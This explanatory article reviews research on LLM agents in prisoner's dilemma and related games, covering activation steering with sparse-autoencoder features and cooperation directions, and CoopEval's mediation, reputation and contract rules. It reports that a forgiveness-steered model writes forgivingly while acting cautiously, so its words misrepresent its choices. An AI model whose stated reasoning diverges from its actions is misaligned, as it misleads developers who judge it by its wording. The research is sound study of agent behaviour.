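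A few lines of ordinary code could enforce the budget more reliably by blocking any purchase above it, whatever the opponent argued. That would prevent the worst deals, but the model could still reveal the limit or concede all the way up to it.

### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to calculate a new list. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,048 numbers per piece. To steer a model without changing the prompt, researchers take another list of the same length, called a direction, multiply it by a chosen strength, and add it to the activations at one or more layers. Later layers use the altered activations, which changes the probability of each possible next word, including the words for the moves in the game.

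The hard part is finding a useful direction. To find one, Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into thousands of features, some of which respond mainly to one recognizable topic. The game was an iterated prisoner's dilemma about investments, with payoffs of T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0, and neutral names for the moves ("project green" and "project blue"). Chojnacki showed the models each of the 64 possible three-round histories and measured how likely they were to defect in the fourth round, rather than having them play full games.

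| Model and feature | Defection without steering | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, "sacrifice" | about 55% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemma-2B, the word "green" | about 55% | 23% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, "good faith/bad faith" | about 70% | 47% | 75% |

Chojnacki considers the good-faith feature the most promising and reports that it lowers defection by 28 percentage points. That figure is the difference between adding the feature and subtracting it. The reduction is about 23 points compared with leaving the model alone. The paper's appendix also lists the two defection rates behind the 28-point figure, 47% and 75%, the other way round, so it isn't certain that adding the feature reduces defection. A feature for "trust" had almost no effect on Gemma-2B, while the one for "green", the name of the cooperative option, worked about as well as "sacrifice".

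A lower defection rate does not show that a model is harder to exploit. Gemma-2B with "sacrifice" added defected 22% of the time on average across the 64 histories, and in half of those histories the partner had defected in the latest round. Even if all the model's defections fell in that half, it defected at most 44% of the time after a defection and cooperated at least 56% of the time. That is above the 50% that generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive in an endless game with these payoffs. The steered model would therefore be exploitable unless it retaliated much more against a partner that kept defecting. Because the histories were fixed, the experiment did not test whether an opponent could exploit it.

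Steering can also change what a model writes more than what it does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) computed an altruism direction in Qwen 2.5-7B by subtracting the model's average activations when it gave selfish answers from those when it gave altruistic ones. They computed a forgiveness direction the same way. Adding the altruism direction raised the average amount the model gave away, out of $100, from $15 to $55. Adding the forgiveness direction made its answers sound more forgiving in every game, as rated by another language model, but its choices became less forgiving in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it before. There, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent cautious sums of around $30, so a developer who checked only the wording would wrongly think that the steering had worked.

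Sun and Zhang also found that a model's own altruism and its expectation of altruism from others correspond to partly different directions, so a developer might be able to make an agent generous without making it gullible. Sun and Zhang tested only single decisions, so it isn't known how such an agent would do against an opponent who learned its habits.

### A direction that switches cooperation on and off

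In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied why some models cooperate when defecting would score more. The Nash equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, since neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The researchers had four open models play 50 rounds of the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the models answered without reasoning, the three larger ones cooperated with copies of themselves in every round, while Llama 3 8B nearly always defected.

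To examine how Llama 3 8B reached its decision, they then calculated which move it would favor if processing stopped after each of its 32 layers. For roughly the first three quarters of the layers, it favored defecting. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, and the last layer reduced it to 39%. Llama 3 70B showed a similar late rise but ended at 82%.

The size of this last correction fits the models' direct answers better than it fits their play after reasoning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it tracks play after reasoning, but their own results contradict this, because Llama 3 70B defected almost every time when it reasoned first.

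A single direction controlled whether Llama 3 8B cooperated. The researchers fixed how much of this direction was present at one layer, just before the model chose its move. As they raised this value from its lowest setting to its highest, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%, and the model's text stayed fluent. Adding the direction at several layers instead also worked, but at high strengths the text broke down into repetition.

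The control works in both directions, and the paper warns that pushing a model towards equilibrium play makes it more exploitative in negotiations, auctions and the use of shared resources. Pushing it the other way makes it easier to exploit. When test prompts described games in which both players had defected for 5 to 24 rounds in a row, the model at the highest setting was almost certain to cooperate. If it kept cooperating at that rate, a partner that always defected would earn about 4.7 points a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

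A fixed steering setting makes the model more or less cooperative overall, but the model needs to respond to its partner to be protected from exploitation. A program could change the setting after each round based on what the partner did, but then the strategy would come from the program rather than the model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured only the steered model's next move, so they didn't test it against any live opponent.

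The effect may not extend far beyond this game either. When "Circle" and "Square" replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, and the late rise in Llama 3 8B disappeared. A deployed agent negotiating a contract would rarely see a choice labeled "Cooperate". In a stag hunt, the direction that increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma made the model more likely to choose the safe option over the cooperative one.

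Without steering, the larger models were also less exploitable than their play against copies of themselves suggests. When paired with Llama 3 8B, they soon defected too, cooperating in at most about 9% of rounds on average. The smaller model therefore earned less than 1.4 points a round by defecting.

### Four ways to change the game

Instructions and steering protect an agent only if its owner or developer chooses to use them. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to test rules that should make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. They compared four kinds of rule:

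- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and see one another's recent moves.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and see each partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** a player can let a mediator choose its move. The mediator's choice depends on how many players delegate to it, and everyone knows its rule in advance.
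- **Contracts:** players can agree to payments between them that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the models voted, and they then played under the winner.

The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The other games were a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, each earns that many points. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Both do well by naming 5, but each can gain by going one lower than the other.

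The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues prompted each one to maximize its own points. When rounds repeated, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, except under reputation, where partners had to vary.

The next table shows their reported payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). In the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, this percentage equals the share of cooperative moves.

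| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single round) | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

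These rules helped GPT-4o, the most exploitable model. Without them, it still cooperated about half the time in the prisoner's dilemma and averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point it could have secured by defecting. Its average rose to 1.75 with repetition, 1.61 with contracts and 1.31 with mediation.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. With no rule, cooperation almost vanished. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population reached at least 99% of the payoff for full cooperation, so exploiting others was not a winning strategy among these six models under those rules. But the simulation only changed how common each model was. It doesn't show what an opponent trained to beat the rules could do, which the researchers leave to future work.

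### When partners change

Repetition supports cooperation because the player who suffers a defection can punish it. When partners change, someone else has to punish the defector, with only a record to judge by. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 77% to 41% with changing partners, even though that record was available.

The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. But they placed too little trust in good records, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. In the public-goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all but the Gemini models defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round.

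The models cooperated less with the fuller record than with the simple one, even though the fuller record lets players distinguish someone who defected on a cooperator from someone who was punishing a defector. With the simple record, a model that retaliates can look like an exploiter. The models also cooperated less in longer games, although a longer game gives players more reason to protect their reputations. With the simple record, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 54% at δ = 0.7 and 32% at δ = 0.9.

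An opponent that knew that only three rounds were visible could defect, cooperate until the defection dropped out of the record, and defect again. On a real platform, it might also return under a new name. CoopEval didn't test either tactic.

Gossip could spread information further than a short record does. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents never meet the same partner twice, but they receive messages from the community and are prompted to use them to avoid being exploited. They are also prompted to choose the tone and message that best serve their own objective, which gives an exploiter a reason to spread false reports.

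### How a mediator protects a player

A well-designed mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Each player gets 2 points if both delegate, and 1 if one delegates and the other defects. A player who delegates therefore never gets the sucker's payoff of 0, however its opponent adapts.

The protection depends on the mediator's design. A mediator that cooperated even for a lone delegator would let the other player defect and take 3 points. Delegating to the mediators the models proposed was a Nash equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and less often in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which is the main reason mediation scored below contracts.

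### How a binding contract removes the gain from defecting

Suppose two players in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects transfers 2 points to the other player. Each cell lists the model's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates, no contract** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Model defects, no contract** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
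| **Model cooperates, with contract** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Model defects, with contract** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

1. Without the contract, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 points instead of 2. The payment reduces the 3 to 1, so defecting now costs a point.
2. If the partner defects, cooperating without the contract earns 0. The partner's payment raises this to 2.
3. If both defect, the two payments cancel out and each still gets 1 point.
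4. Cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

Any payment larger than both T − R and P − S makes cooperation the better move. Both differences are 1 here, so a payment of 1.5 is enough. A payment of R − S, or 2 points, also compensates the victim in full. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it would take a payment of more than 2 points to deter defection and a payment of 3 to compensate the victim in full.

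The contract protects a cooperator better than tit-for-tat does, because it doesn't depend on future rounds or on how the opponent thinks. Once it is in force, an opponent can't push a cooperator below 2 points, however well it has studied the model. Chatting made students much more cooperative with GPT-5.2, but unenforced promises don't give this protection, because defecting after one still earns more points in a single round.

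An adaptive opponent would therefore target the agreement itself, most simply by refusing to sign it. CoopEval's contracts took effect only if every player accepted, so one refusal left everyone playing the original game. A model relying on the contract for protection would then have to notice that the contract was not in force.

An opponent could also propose contract terms that favor itself. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 for full cooperation. The models contributed 88% of the time overall, so missing contributions can't explain Claude's low score, and transfers under the contracts must account for most of it. Claude could have secured 1 point by refusing to sign and contributing nothing. A contract can therefore keep a group cooperating while leaving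 one member worse off, though Claude's results varied widely across the three repetitions, so the size of its loss is uncertain.

A contract also needs someone who can see what each player did and collect the payments. This is easy in a game run by a program, but harder in a price negotiation, where the seller can't observe whether the buyer lied about its price limit and so can't charge it for lying.
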